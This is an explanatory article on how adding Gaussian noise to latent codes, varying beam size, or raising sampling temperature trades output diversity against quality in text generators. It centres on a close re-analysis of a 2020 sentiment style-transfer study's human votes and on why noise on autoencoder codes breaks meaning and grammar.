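# The trade-off between output diversity and output quality when text generation is widened by noise or beam-search variation

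## What do diversity and quality mean when a model gives several outputs?

A text generator is a program that takes an input, such as a question or a sentence to rewrite, and produces new text from it. Nearly all text generators are now neural networks. One good output is enough for many uses, but when users want several to choose from, developers can add random noise to the numbers inside the network, change how widely it searches for a good sentence, or loosen the way it picks words. The extra variety often lowers quality, because some of the new outputs no longer mean what they should and some are ungrammatical. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a benchmarking platform for text generators, named this quality-diversity trade-off as one of the field's problems and complained that some newly released models only shifted the balance between the two.

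Diverse outputs are useful only when an input has more than one correct answer. This is true of text style transfer, in which a system rewrites a sentence in a different style but keeps the rest of its content. In a popular version, the style is sentiment, and the system turns a negative review into a positive one. *Learning to Generate Multiple Style Transfer Outputs for an Input Sentence* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives two rewrites of the complaint "This heavy vacuum sucks" that would both be correct. They are the first two entries in the left-hand column of the table below, and the other entries are illustrative.

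| Varied and good | Near-copies | Varied, but two lose the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| This lightweight vacuum is simply effective. | This light vacuum is great. | This lightweight vacuum is simply effective. |
| This easy-to-carry vacuum picks up dust and trash amazingly well. | This light vacuum is good. | The pasta here is wonderful. |
| So light, and it cleans beautifully! | This light vacuum is really great. | Our guide was funny and kind. |

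All nine sentences are positive and written in decent English. But someone choosing among the near-copies effectively has only one option. The right-hand column looks at least as varied as the left-hand one, but it also has only one usable option, because a sentence praising pasta is not a rewrite of a complaint about a vacuum cleaner.

### How a model generates text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", in their example, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The program picks one word, appends it to the text, and computes fresh probabilities for the word after that. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

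Systems that translate or rewrite usually have two parts. An encoder turns the input sentence x into an internal representation h, and a decoder produces the output y one word at a time from h and the words already written. The chapter *Machine Translation* in the same textbook writes this as h = encoder(x) and y_(t+1) = decoder(h, y_1, …, y_t). The representation h, which can be a vector or a sequence of vectors, is the latent code. In Lin and colleagues' system, the code for a sentence's content has one vector of 256 numbers per word, so the four words of the vacuum complaint become 1,024 numbers. Large language models such as GPT and Claude have no separate encoder, but they still turn the input into vectors, layer by layer, before producing the first word of the answer.

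Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, but this may not produce the most probable sequence. *Machine Translation* illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of "yes", "ok" and a marker that ends the sentence. At the first step, "yes" has probability 0.5 and "ok" has 0.4, so greedy decoding takes "yes". The most probable next word is another "yes", at 0.4, which gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. But after "ok", a second "ok" has probability 0.7, which gives "ok ok" a higher probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

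Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial sentences. At each step it extends each one with every word in the vocabulary, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and keeps the k most probable results, where k is the beam size. With k = 1 this is greedy decoding, which returns "yes yes". With k = 2 it also keeps "ok" after the first step and finds "ok ok". Varying k can therefore produce different outputs. Beam search also ends with k finished sentences, and a user can ask to see all of them instead of only the most probable one.

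Greedy decoding and beam search involve no chance, so each returns the same text when run twice on the same input with the same settings. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts this as an advantage for formal documents, where varying outputs could be confusing. Beam search is still the most common choice in machine translation, typically with a beam width k between 5 and 10. Conversational and creative systems have largely dropped it, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

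What most large language models use is sampling: the program draws the next word at random, so that a word with probability 0.3 comes up three times in ten. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the odds before the draw. If p_i is the original probability of word i, its new probability is

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the words in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin instead divide the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, which gives the same result. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it. Suppose a model is rewriting the vacuum complaint, has got as far as "This vacuum is", and has only three candidates for the next word:

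| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| quiet | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| soup | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

At T = 0.5, for instance, the formula squares each probability, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divides by their sum, 0.46. "Light" fits the complaint about weight. "Quiet" makes a good sentence, but about something the customer never mentioned, and "soup" makes no sense. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the chance of "soup", and the risk of nonsense grows with each word. If every word in a ten-word sentence had the same chance of being nonsense as "soup" has here, the chance of a sentence with no nonsense would be about 80% at T = 0.5, 35% at T = 1 and 12% at T = 2.

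A real vocabulary contains many unsuitable words like "soup". Each is improbable, but Jurafsky and Martin explain that plain sampling picks such words often enough to produce weird sentences. Two common methods exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens (this k is unrelated to the beam size), while top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p.

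Variety can therefore enter a generator at three places:

- **The internal representation.** The developer replaces the latent code z with z + ε, where every coordinate of ε is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. Decoding then proceeds as usual.
- **The search procedure.** The developer runs beam search with different values of k, or takes several sentences from one beam.
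- **The token distribution.** The developer samples, and raises T or admits more of the tail to get more variety.

These interventions act at different points in generation. Noise on the latent code changes what the decoder starts from, so a single draw can affect the whole sentence. Temperature changes the word probabilities at every step. Beam size changes only how many paths the search explores, not the latent code or the probabilities.

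### Quality belongs to an output, diversity to a set

Unlike quality, diversity cannot be judged from a single sentence. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) defines both for a model p. Quality is the average human rating of the sentences the model produces, Q(p) = E[HJ(x)], where HJ(x) is the human judgement of a single sentence x. Diversity is the Shannon entropy, H(p) = −E[log p(x)], which is zero if the model always produces the same sentence and grows as the probability spreads over more sentences.

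How much diversity and quality matter depends on the task. In translation, accuracy matters most and alternatives are a bonus. In conversation, Zhang and colleagues point out, "I don't know" is usually a reasonable reply, but a chatbot that gives it at every turn is dull to talk to. Their example concerns repetition across different inputs. The vacuum example concerns a narrower kind of diversity, which is how much the outputs for the same input differ from each other.

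A model that picks evenly among the three near-copies in the table has the same entropy, log 3, as one that picks evenly among the three good and varied rewrites. To tell the two models apart, we have to compare the wording of their outputs.

Quality, for its part, is several things at once. Researchers on style transfer conventionally judge a rewrite on three dimensions, which Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, list together with the usual automatic measures:

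- **Task success**, here called style transfer accuracy, is whether the output has the style it was supposed to get. A trained classifier usually decides.
- **Content preservation** is how far the output keeps the meaning of the input that it was supposed to keep. The usual proxies are word overlap with the input, or similarity between numerical representations of the two sentences.
- **Fluency** is how grammatical and natural the output reads, whatever it says. The common proxy is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text easy to predict.

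The qualification "that it was supposed to keep" matters for sentiment because turning a complaint into praise changes what the sentence means. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Text Style Transfer*, concede that one could object to calling sentiment a style for this reason. In practice, researchers treat the sentiment as style and the rest, such as the product and the features under review, as content. Lin and colleagues' content score follows this division. It removes the words that are much more frequent in one style than in the other, averages the vectors of the remaining words, and compares the averages for input and output.

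An output can fail on any one of the three while succeeding on the other two. "The pasta here is wonderful" is positive and fluent but has lost all the content. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) describes a subtler case, in which a system flips the sentiment correctly but alters a place name. It also describes the opposite failure, in which a system reproduces its input too faithfully, so content and fluency stay high but little or no style transfer takes place. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) recounts that researchers found accurate style and similar content do not guarantee a natural sentence.

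Real systems make these errors. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, asked language models to rewrite a customer's negative remark, that Matt "wasn't that cool and not that helpful", as a positive one. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, returned "Also, Matt wasn't that cool, and he was very helpful." The sentence is fluent and still about Matt, but only half of the sentiment has changed. Across their English sentiment test, with instructions but no worked examples, ChatGLM2-6B reached the target style in 86.3% of cases, with a content similarity of 64.4 out of 100. BLOOM-7B scored higher on content, at 77.4, but reached the target style in only 37.8% of cases. Even with one output per sentence, which model ranks higher depends on whether they are compared on style or content.

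### Self-BLEU, with a worked pair

The most common way to compare the wording of several outputs is self-BLEU, which Zhu and colleagues adapted from the machine-translation metric BLEU. BLEU scores a candidate sentence by the share of its word sequences that also occur in a reference sentence. It computes this share separately for single words, pairs, triples and so on up to a chosen length, takes the geometric mean of the shares, and applies a penalty if the candidate is too short. Self-BLEU treats each generated sentence as the candidate and the other generated sentences as references, then averages the scores. A higher self-BLEU means that the outputs are more alike and therefore less diverse.

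Zhu and colleagues applied self-BLEU to a whole collection of generated text. Lin and colleagues adapted it to single inputs. They ran each input through the system five times, scored all ten pairs of outputs, and averaged over the test set. They reported 100 minus self-BLEU, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, so that a higher number means more variety.

Two of their system's outputs for the input "I will never go to this restaurant again" can serve as the worked pair:

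- I will definitely go to this restaurant again.
- I will definitely go to this place again.

The two outputs have eight words each, and seven of the eight match. Each output has seven pairs of neighbouring words, of which five match and the two containing "restaurant" or "place" do not. With sequences of up to two words, BLEU is the square root of 7/8 × 5/7, which is 0.79, or 79 out of 100. The outputs are equally long, so BLEU applies no length penalty. Their diversity score is 100 − 79 = 21. Counting sequences of up to four words lowers BLEU to 71 and raises the diversity score to 29, so scores are comparable only when they use the same maximum sequence length.

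The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) observes that researchers seldom report such a number alone, because diversity can come at the expense of quality. The same system's remaining output for the restaurant sentence was the ungrammatical "I will continue go to this restaurant again." Paired with the "definitely go to this restaurant" version, it also scores 21 on sequences of up to two words, but it scores 41 on sequences of up to four, well above the grammatical alternative.

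## What did a 2020 style-transfer study find about noise and random beam sizes?

Lin and colleagues built the model that produced the restaurant rewrites because existing style-transfer models gave only one rewrite per input. For comparison, they made two of those existing models produce several rewrites in the easiest ways available, by adding Gaussian noise or drawing the beam size at random. The models are small by today's standards, but the comparison is still useful because people judged both diversity and quality, at five noise levels and with four sets of beam sizes.

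### The two baselines and the rival method

*Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) introduced the cross-aligned auto-encoder, or CAE. Its encoder turns a sentence into a content code, which should hold everything except the style. Its decoder writes a new sentence from the content code and a style code that stands for "positive" or "negative". The program turns a complaint into praise by keeping the content code and switching the style code.

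Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018) introduced the other baseline, BTS, in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*. BTS translates the English sentence into French and encodes the French, on the theory that translation keeps the meaning but loses much of the author's style. It then uses separate decoders to generate positive and negative sentences, rather than a style code.

Both models normally give one output per input. To vary the outputs, Lin and colleagues either added noise with σ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10, or drew a beam size at random for each output from {1, 5}, {1, 5, 10} or {1, 5, 10, 15}. They also tested a fixed beam size of 1, which is greedy decoding.

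The study's own model gets its variety from real sentences. To rewrite "I will never go to this restaurant again", it picks a random positive review from the training data, extracts the review's style code, and combines that with the complaint's content code. In the paper's example, the review "This is definitely the best store!" leads to "I will definitely go to this restaurant again!", while "I love drinking bubble milk tea" leads to "I would love to visit this restaurant again."

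Let c_k be the content vector for word k, and let a and b be the two vectors that make up the style code. The program combines them as

z_k = a × (c_k − mean(c)) / sd(c) + b

where the mean and standard deviation run over the words of the sentence. The program does this separately for each of the 256 coordinates. Suppose that one coordinate has the values 2, 4 and 6 for a three-word sentence, and that the borrowed review has a = 0.5 and b = 1 there. The new values are 0.39, 1 and 1.61. The average and the spread now come from the review, but the words keep their order and relative spacing. Another review would supply a different a and b, and so probably a different output. Because a and b always come from a real sentence in the target style, the decoder receives codes similar to those in its training, which random noise does not guarantee.

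Lin and colleagues used Yelp restaurant reviews of up to 15 words and Amazon product reviews of 8 to 25 words. The training sets contain about 444,000 Yelp sentences and 555,000 Amazon sentences, each labeled positive or negative but without example rewrites.

### Noise raised the automatic diversity scores

The table gives the diversity scores (100 minus self-BLEU) for word sequences of up to four and up to two words.

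| Model | Amazon, up to 4 | Amazon, up to 2 | Yelp, up to 4 | Yelp, up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAE | 2.60 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| CAE + noise | 33.01 | 24.66 | 16.91 | 11.73 |
| BTS + noise | 39.22 | 30.48 | 48.36 | 37.38 |
| Style sampling (Lin and colleagues) | 46.31 | 36.01 | 58.29 | 42.34 |

Plain CAE scores close to zero on diversity because it returns nearly the same sentence every time. Noise makes its outputs much more varied, though only half as much on Yelp as on Amazon. Sampling style codes gives the most variety on both datasets.

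Lin and colleagues do not state which σ produced these scores or give automatic scores for random beam sizes. Some of the measured variety may come from garbled sentences, which even their own model sometimes produced. For example, it turned a complaint about a broken air conditioner into "I love here but was but as well feel's me work too."

### The workers' votes

Lin and colleagues used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge quality. In an earlier pilot, 23 participants had voted for the sentence closest in meaning to the input but opposite in sentiment. These votes were hard to interpret, so the final questionnaire split the judgement into separate questions.

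Each worker saw a Yelp sentence and two sets of five rewrites, one from style sampling and one from a baseline. For each question, the worker chose one set or "no preference". The diversity question asked which set had "more diverse sentences with the same meaning". The overall question covered content and style together, but not fluency.

Each cell in the next two tables gives the percentage of votes for style sampling, followed by the percentage for the baseline. The remaining votes were for "no preference".

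**Style sampling against CAE**

| CAE setting | Diversity | Content | Fluency | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.001 | 72.22 / 11.62 | 42.42 / 14.14 | 51.52 / 13.13 | 36.36 / 34.85 | 51.01 / 12.12 |
| σ = 0.01 | 72.73 / 12.63 | 42.93 / 13.13 | 41.41 / 13.64 | 30.30 / 34.34 | 51.01 / 15.15 |
| σ = 0.1 | 60.10 / 11.11 | 43.94 / 13.13 | 48.48 / 9.09 | 34.34 / 36.36 | 47.47 / 13.13 |
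| σ = 1 | 56.57 / 15.15 | 48.48 / 15.66 | 41.41 / 20.71 | 24.24 / 38.89 | 50.00 / 16.67 |
| σ = 10 | 48.99 / 11.62 | 44.95 / 13.64 | 37.88 / 20.71 | 30.81 / 33.33 | 44.44 / 21.21 |
| k = 1 | 68.18 / 14.65 | 42.42 / 9.09 | 46.97 / 15.15 | 33.84 / 36.36 | 43.94 / 14.14 |
| k from {1, 5} | 76.77 / 12.12 | 43.43 / 10.61 | 45.96 / 13.13 | 36.87 / 36.87 | 48.48 / 13.64 |
| k from {1, 5, 10} | 71.72 / 13.13 | 41.92 / 11.62 | 44.44 / 14.14 | 32.32 / 40.91 | 46.46 / 15.15 |
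| k from {1, 5, 10, 15} | 73.74 / 13.64 | 43.94 / 12.63 | 50.51 / 12.63 | 31.31 / 35.35 | 47.47 / 15.66 |

**Style sampling against BTS**

| BTS setting | Diversity | Content | Fluency | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.001 | 66.67 / 11.11 | 37.88 / 14.65 | 43.94 / 13.13 | 34.34 / 35.35 | 43.43 / 16.16 |
| σ = 0.01 | 54.55 / 13.13 | 38.38 / 16.16 | 44.95 / 20.20 | 37.88 / 39.39 | 46.46 / 19.19 |
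| σ = 0.1 | 50.51 / 13.64 | 42.42 / 15.66 | 45.96 / 17.68 | 29.80 / 40.91 | 50.51 / 14.14 |
| σ = 1 | 38.89 / 14.14 | 42.93 / 16.67 | 46.97 / 19.70 | 33.33 / 35.35 | 52.53 / 23.23 |
| σ = 10 | 63.64 / 11.11 | 50.51 / 15.66 | 55.56 / 19.19 | 34.34 / 35.35 | 59.60 / 21.72 |
| k = 1 | 72.22 / 12.63 | 45.96 / 9.60 | 41.41 / 15.66 | 31.31 / 40.40 | 56.06 / 11.11 |
| k from {1, 5} | 71.72 / 14.14 | 39.39 / 11.62 | 48.48 / 14.14 | 37.88 / 42.42 | 48.99 / 15.15 |
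| k from {1, 5, 10} | 71.72 / 14.65 | 36.87 / 15.66 | 44.95 / 16.16 | 37.88 / 36.87 | 47.47 / 17.17 |
| k from {1, 5, 10, 15} | 72.73 / 15.66 | 44.95 / 8.59 | 41.92 / 12.12 | 36.36 / 35.86 | 56.57 / 12.12 |

These figures come from the appendix. In the main text, Lin and colleagues show only the σ = 0.001 row for each baseline, and the diversity and fluency columns are swapped. According to the main text, style sampling beat CAE with 51.52% of the votes on diversity and 72.22% on fluency. The appendix reverses these two numbers, and the BTS figures are swapped in the same way. The appendix labels are almost certainly correct, because with them the lead in diversity shrinks as CAE gets noisier. With the main text's labels, the lead in fluency would shrink most, which would imply that noise mainly improved CAE's grammar.

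Showing only σ = 0.001 in the main text also favours style sampling, because the baseline's outputs vary least at the weakest noise level. Style sampling's lead in diversity is much smaller at higher noise levels, which the main text does not mention.

The paper also has smaller errors. The number of test sentences is 250 in the main text but 200 in the appendix. Two sets of votes in the comparison with CAE do not add up to 100. The votes on content at k = 1 total 100.31, and those on overall quality with the largest beam set total 76.77. In both cases, the error is probably in the "no preference" figure, which the tables above omit.

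Nearly every percentage corresponds to a whole number of votes out of 198, so each row is probably based on about 198 votes. If so, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way for a share near 50%, and about 5 for a share near 14%. It would be wider if several of the votes concerned the same sentence. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the workers agreed with each other. This omission is common in the field. In *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer*, Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found agreement statistics in only 20% of the papers they examined.

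### Noise narrowed the diversity gap, but random beam sizes did not

As the noise level σ rises from 0.001 to 10, the share of workers who found style sampling more diverse than CAE falls from 72.22% to 48.99%, a drop too large to put down to chance. The share with "no preference" rises from 16.16% to 39.39%, while the share who found the noisy CAE outputs more diverse is 11.62% at both ends.

Against BTS, the share for style sampling falls further, to 38.89% at σ = 1, then rises back to 63.64% at σ = 10. The rise may be due to the wording of the question, which asked workers to look for diverse sentences with the same meaning. If the strongest noise made BTS lose the meaning, its extra variety would no longer have counted.

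Random beam sizes did not make the output of CAE or BTS more diverse. Style sampling received 68.18% of the diversity votes against CAE with a fixed beam size of 1, and between 71.72% and 76.77% when the beam size varied. Against BTS, it received about 72% whether the beam size was fixed or varied. Searching more widely through the same probabilities often produces the same sentence or a similar one.

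The rows for k = 1 also help show how carefully the workers voted. If Lin and colleagues added no noise in these runs, greedy decoding made the baseline's five outputs identical. Workers still chose CAE's five identical sentences as the more diverse set in 14.65% of votes, and expressed no preference in another 17.17%. If careless workers spread their votes evenly over the three options, nearly half of the votes on this question were careless. A baseline share of 10% to 15% may therefore mean that almost nobody who read the sentences preferred the baseline.

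### Did noise damage the sentences?

The noisy baselines do not lose votes on content or fluency as σ rises, which they should if noise destroyed meaning and grammar. CAE's share of content votes stays between 13% and 16% at all five noise levels, and is lower, at 9.09%, with k = 1 and no noise. Its share of fluency votes rises from 13.13% at σ = 0.001 to 20.71% at σ = 10.

Noise may still have done harm. CAE's content share was already about as low as careless voting would make it, so it had little room to fall. The model was also weak to begin with. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), which introduced another style-transfer system, had workers rate CAE's Yelp outputs from 1 to 5 for grammar, content and style. Only 14% scored at least 4 on all three. Workers may not notice further damage when most of the sentences are already poor.

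The BTS results are a better hint that noise damages quality. As σ rises, the share of workers who prefer style sampling increases at every step, from 37.88% to 50.51% on content, from 43.94% to 55.56% on fluency and from 43.43% to 59.60% overall. These votes come from "no preference", since BTS's own share does not fall. But the comparison with greedy BTS (k = 1), which has no noise, weakens the case. Style sampling already had 45.96% on content and 56.06% overall against greedy BTS, more than it had at σ = 1. Noisy BTS is clearly further behind than greedy BTS only on fluency at σ = 10.

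The clearest evidence that noise lowers quality is in the appendix, where Lin and colleagues write that outputs were poor when the noise level σ exceeded 10, so they set 10 as the maximum. They give no scores or examples for higher noise levels.

### Why did the baselines lose on content?

Style sampling wins on content in all 18 rows of the two tables, usually by about three to one. This is surprising because it lost on content in another part of the study, where workers compared single rewrites instead of sets of five. Lin and colleagues also included two more baselines there. MD is a relative of CAE with a separate decoder for each style, and DR is the system from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, which borrows phrases from similar sentences in the target style. Style sampling is again listed first in each cell.

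| Baseline, one output each | Style | Content | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAE | 37.85 / 30.56 | 23.26 / 36.81 | 25.00 / 23.26 | 31.94 / 30.56 |
| MD | 48.86 / 29.26 | 19.60 / 27.56 | 25.64 / 27.35 | 41.76 / 28.41 |
| BTS | 37.59 / 30.66 | 36.13 / 40.88 | 26.28 / 16.79 | 37.59 / 30.29 |
| DR | 61.81 / 26.30 | 12.90 / 18.09 | 19.43 / 22.61 | 53.43 / 24.96 |

All four baselines beat style sampling on content, with CAE winning by 36.81% to 23.26%. When the workers judged sets of five, CAE lost by 42.42% to 14.14% at σ = 0.001. It also lost with k = 1 and no noise, by 42.42% to 9.09%, so something other than noise must have changed between the two parts of the study.

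One possibility is that the workers judged different versions of CAE. For the single rewrites, Lin and colleagues used sentences already published by other researchers. For the sets of five, they had to run the models themselves, and they report adding noise during training for the noisy versions. Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, retrained several style-transfer models from scratch and found that style accuracy could differ by up to 5 percentage points, and BLEU by up to 8 points, between runs of the same design. Differences of that size would probably not turn a clear win into a three-to-one defeat, but a badly trained copy might.

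Showing workers five rewrites instead of one could also change the result, even if the workers are careful. Suppose one model produces five varied rewrites, each with an independent 40% chance of keeping the content. Another model repeats the same rewrite five times, and that rewrite keeps the content for 50% of inputs. The repetitive model does better on single rewrites, but the varied model produces at least one rewrite that keeps the content for 92% of inputs (1 − 0.6⁵), compared with 50% for the repetitive model. A worker who judges each set by its best sentence would prefer the varied model, and so might a user who wants options.

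The third explanation is that the workers' opinion of variety affected their other answers, which psychologists call the halo effect. A worker who notices that five sentences are nearly identical may decide the system is poor and mark the set down on content and fluency as well. Some findings about crowd workers make this plausible. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* reports that workers judged a sentence largely by comparison with the others they saw alongside it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers pay more attention to a text's form than to its content.

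However, raters do not always treat separate questions as one. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares human scores on different criteria across six text-generation tasks and finds mostly low to moderate correlations, but in machine translation, fluency and faithfulness to the source had a correlation of 0.69.

The votes fit the halo explanation only in part. If variety drove the votes on content and fluency, style sampling's lead on both should shrink as noise makes the baseline more varied. Against CAE, its lead on fluency does shrink, from 38 points at σ = 0.001 to 17 at σ = 10, but its lead on content rises from 28 points to 31. Noise may have won the baseline some content votes by adding variety and lost it others by removing meaning, but the votes don't show these effects separately.

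The style votes do not fit a general halo effect either. Style sampling beat all four baselines on style when workers saw single rewrites, but in the sets of five, the baseline was ahead on style in 14 of the 18 rows, mostly by small margins. Lin and colleagues explain that the baselines often wrote generic sentences that had the right sentiment but did not keep the content. That would account for the baselines' results on both style and content in the sets of five, but it does not explain why CAE and BTS did better on content with single rewrites.

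A different questionnaire could have reduced the uncertainty. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a 2017 competition for data-to-text systems in which the organisers collected ratings of naturalness and quality separately. Workers who rated naturalness did not see the data the text was supposed to express, so content errors could not affect their ratings. Lin and colleagues could similarly have shown workers one rewrite at a time from each noisy set, which would have hidden how varied the set was.

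### Where the noise went

The results are even harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues describe the noise in two ways. They write in the main text that they added it to the models' latent code during training, but in the appendix that they added it to the style code. For CAE these could be different things, since noise on the style code would leave the content code intact, and Shen and colleagues had wanted to keep the content code "rich and unperturbed". For BTS the appendix cannot be literally correct, because BTS has no style code.

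In CAE as Shen and colleagues built it, the content code is the final state of a type of network whose values normally lie between −1 and 1. Noise with σ = 10 would swamp those values, so the output should have little to do with the input. Yet CAE's share on content is 14.14% at σ = 0.001 and 13.64% at σ = 10. Either the noise did not reach the content code, or workers already thought so little of CAE's content that the noise made no difference.

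Lin and colleagues mention adding noise only during training, but they must also have added it when generating sentences to get five different outputs. A decoder trained on noisy codes may have learned to compensate for them, so adding the same noise to a model trained without it could do much more harm.

Lin and colleagues used an automatic content score to test their own model with parts of the training removed. The full model scored 82.64 for style and 83.11 for content. Without the part that taught it to reproduce its input, it scored 100 for style but only 42.46 for content, and its BLEU score fell from 24.5 to zero. Lin and colleagues did not publish the same scores for the noisy baselines, so the study does not directly measure how much meaning was lost as σ increased.

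## Why does noise on a latent code change the meaning and break the grammar?

Training adjusts a decoder to generate good sentences from the codes the encoder produces. Random noise produces other codes, and ordinary training doesn't determine what the decoder will generate from them.

This is easiest to see in an autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input sentence. A good autoencoder returns the original text when given the unaltered code, so researchers can add noise to the code, decode it, and identify and count the words that changed, which they could not do with Lin and colleagues' votes.

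### Training covers only the codes of real sentences

Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, point out that a decoder trains only on the parts of the latent space where the encoder puts sentences, which may be a small part of the whole. Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, note that broad regions of the space contain vectors that correspond to no text.

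Plain training also doesn't make neighbouring codes mean similar things. Suppose two codes differ only in one coordinate, which is 0.50 for "The soup was cold" and 0.51 for "Our guide was funny". If the decoder can distinguish 0.50 from 0.51, it reproduces both sentences perfectly, so training doesn't push the codes apart. Noise that adds 0.01 to that coordinate then turns the first sentence into the second.

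Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, describe an autoencoder that compressed four tokens into 10 numbers and recovered over 99.9% of the tokens. Yet a minor change to the 10 numbers could make the decoder return completely unrelated tokens, and they call the representation "exceptionally brittle". Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues (2026), in *DiLaDiff*, add that training for reconstruction alone tends to push codes apart, leaving large gaps between them.

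### How far does noise move a code?

Small changes to each coordinate of a code can add up to a long move. When noise shifts a code with d coordinates, the squared length of the shift is the sum of d squares that average σ² each. That sum is about dσ², so the length is about σ√d. A code with 256 coordinates moves by about 16σ, and the code for the vacuum complaint, which has 1,024 coordinates in Lin and colleagues' system, moves by about 32σ.

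Random noise moves a latent code in a direction unrelated to meaning. Suppose that one direction in a 256-dimensional space makes a review more positive. Noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension typically moves the code by only σ along that direction, about a sixteenth of the total distance. The rest of the movement is in the other 255 directions, which may not correspond to anything a reader would recognise. Noise is therefore an inefficient way to get a slightly different sentence, and it easily moves the code outside the regions where real sentences lie.

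The harm noise does depends on how widely the codes are spread. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) turned two small open language models, Gemma-3-270M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, into autoencoders. The lower layers turn a text of up to 1,024 tokens into 256 vectors, and the upper layers reconstruct the text from them. The numbers in the codes had a standard deviation of 2.21 in one version of the Qwen autoencoder and 0.97 in another. With noise of σ = 2, the first version's output still had a word similarity of 0.97 (out of 1) to its noise-free output, while the second version scored 0.26. The effect of a given σ is therefore hard to judge without knowing the spread of the codes, and σ = 1 in one model may do more harm than σ = 2 in another.

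More surprisingly, the second version scored 0.9994 at σ = 1, when the noise was as large as the codes. Geometry helps explain this. Suppose codes have 256 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The codes of two unrelated sentences are then about √(2 × 256) = 22.6 apart. Noise with σ = 1 moves the first code by about 16 in a random direction, which increases its distance from the second to about √(3 × 256) = 27.7. The noisy code is still much closer to the original than to the unrelated sentence, so a well-trained decoder can recover the original. Sentences that differ from the original by a single word probably have closer codes, so the decoder will confuse those first.

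Wide codes can tolerate noise better than narrow ones, although the same σ moves them further. *AURORA-LM* (2026) compares autoencoders whose code vectors have between 128 and 1,024 numbers. All recovered the text almost perfectly at low noise, but the narrow codes failed at a much lower σ than the wide ones. A wide code has room to repeat information. If it stores a yes-or-no fact as +1 or −1 in each of d coordinates, the coordinates add up to +d or −d, while the noise in that sum is only about σ√d. Shao and colleagues also widened their codes, from 10 numbers to 128, and trained the decoder on disturbed codes, after which the decoder kept its 99.9% accuracy with noise of about σ = 0.3.

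### From a shifted code to a wrong sentence

At every step, the decoder uses the code to score each possible next word, and greedy decoding picks the word with the highest score. This divides the latent space into regions, one for each highest-scoring word, and two words tie on the boundary between their regions. A small amount of noise can change "light" to "quiet" if the code is near the boundary between them, but has no effect if the code is deep inside the region for "light".

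Suppose that each word of a ten-word sentence has one straight boundary at a distance of 0.5 from the code. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation σ whatever the number of dimensions. If the ten crossings are independent, the chances are:

| σ | A given word changes | All ten words stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.0001% | almost 100% |
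| 0.25 | 2.3% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 18% |
| 1 | 31% | 2.5% |

Real decoders have thousands of curved boundaries at every step, but the pattern should be similar, with the sentence staying the same at first as the noise grows and then changing quickly.

One wrong word can also cause others, because most decoders use the words already written to choose the next one. If noise turns "This vacuum" into "This vacation", "vacation" makes words like "beach" and "hotel" more probable, while the code still favours words like "dust" and "carpet". The decoder may finish a sensible sentence about a holiday, or it may mix the two subjects into nonsense.

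Training does not prepare the decoder for this, since it normally supplies the correct previous words. Low prediction error under those conditions can be misleading. When Pathak and colleagues doubled the size of the small trainable add-on in the Gemma model, its prediction error with correct previous words fell from 0.083 to 0.012, but its BLEU score against the original text (here on a scale from 0 to 1) dropped from 0.966 to 0.533 when it had to continue from its own words.

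They also averaged the codes of pairs of sentences and decoded the result. Like random noise, averaging produces codes that belong to no real sentence. The average of a sentence about a tabby cat beside a cup of tea and one about a golden retriever beside a cup of coffee decoded to a grammatical sentence with the wrong content, about "a tired golden cat" and some coffee. The average of a sentence about a violinist and one about a magician decoded to a sentence with both the wrong content and broken grammar, in which the performer "released a slow melody while confetti while the audience complete silence surprise".

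### Is there a useful amount of noise?

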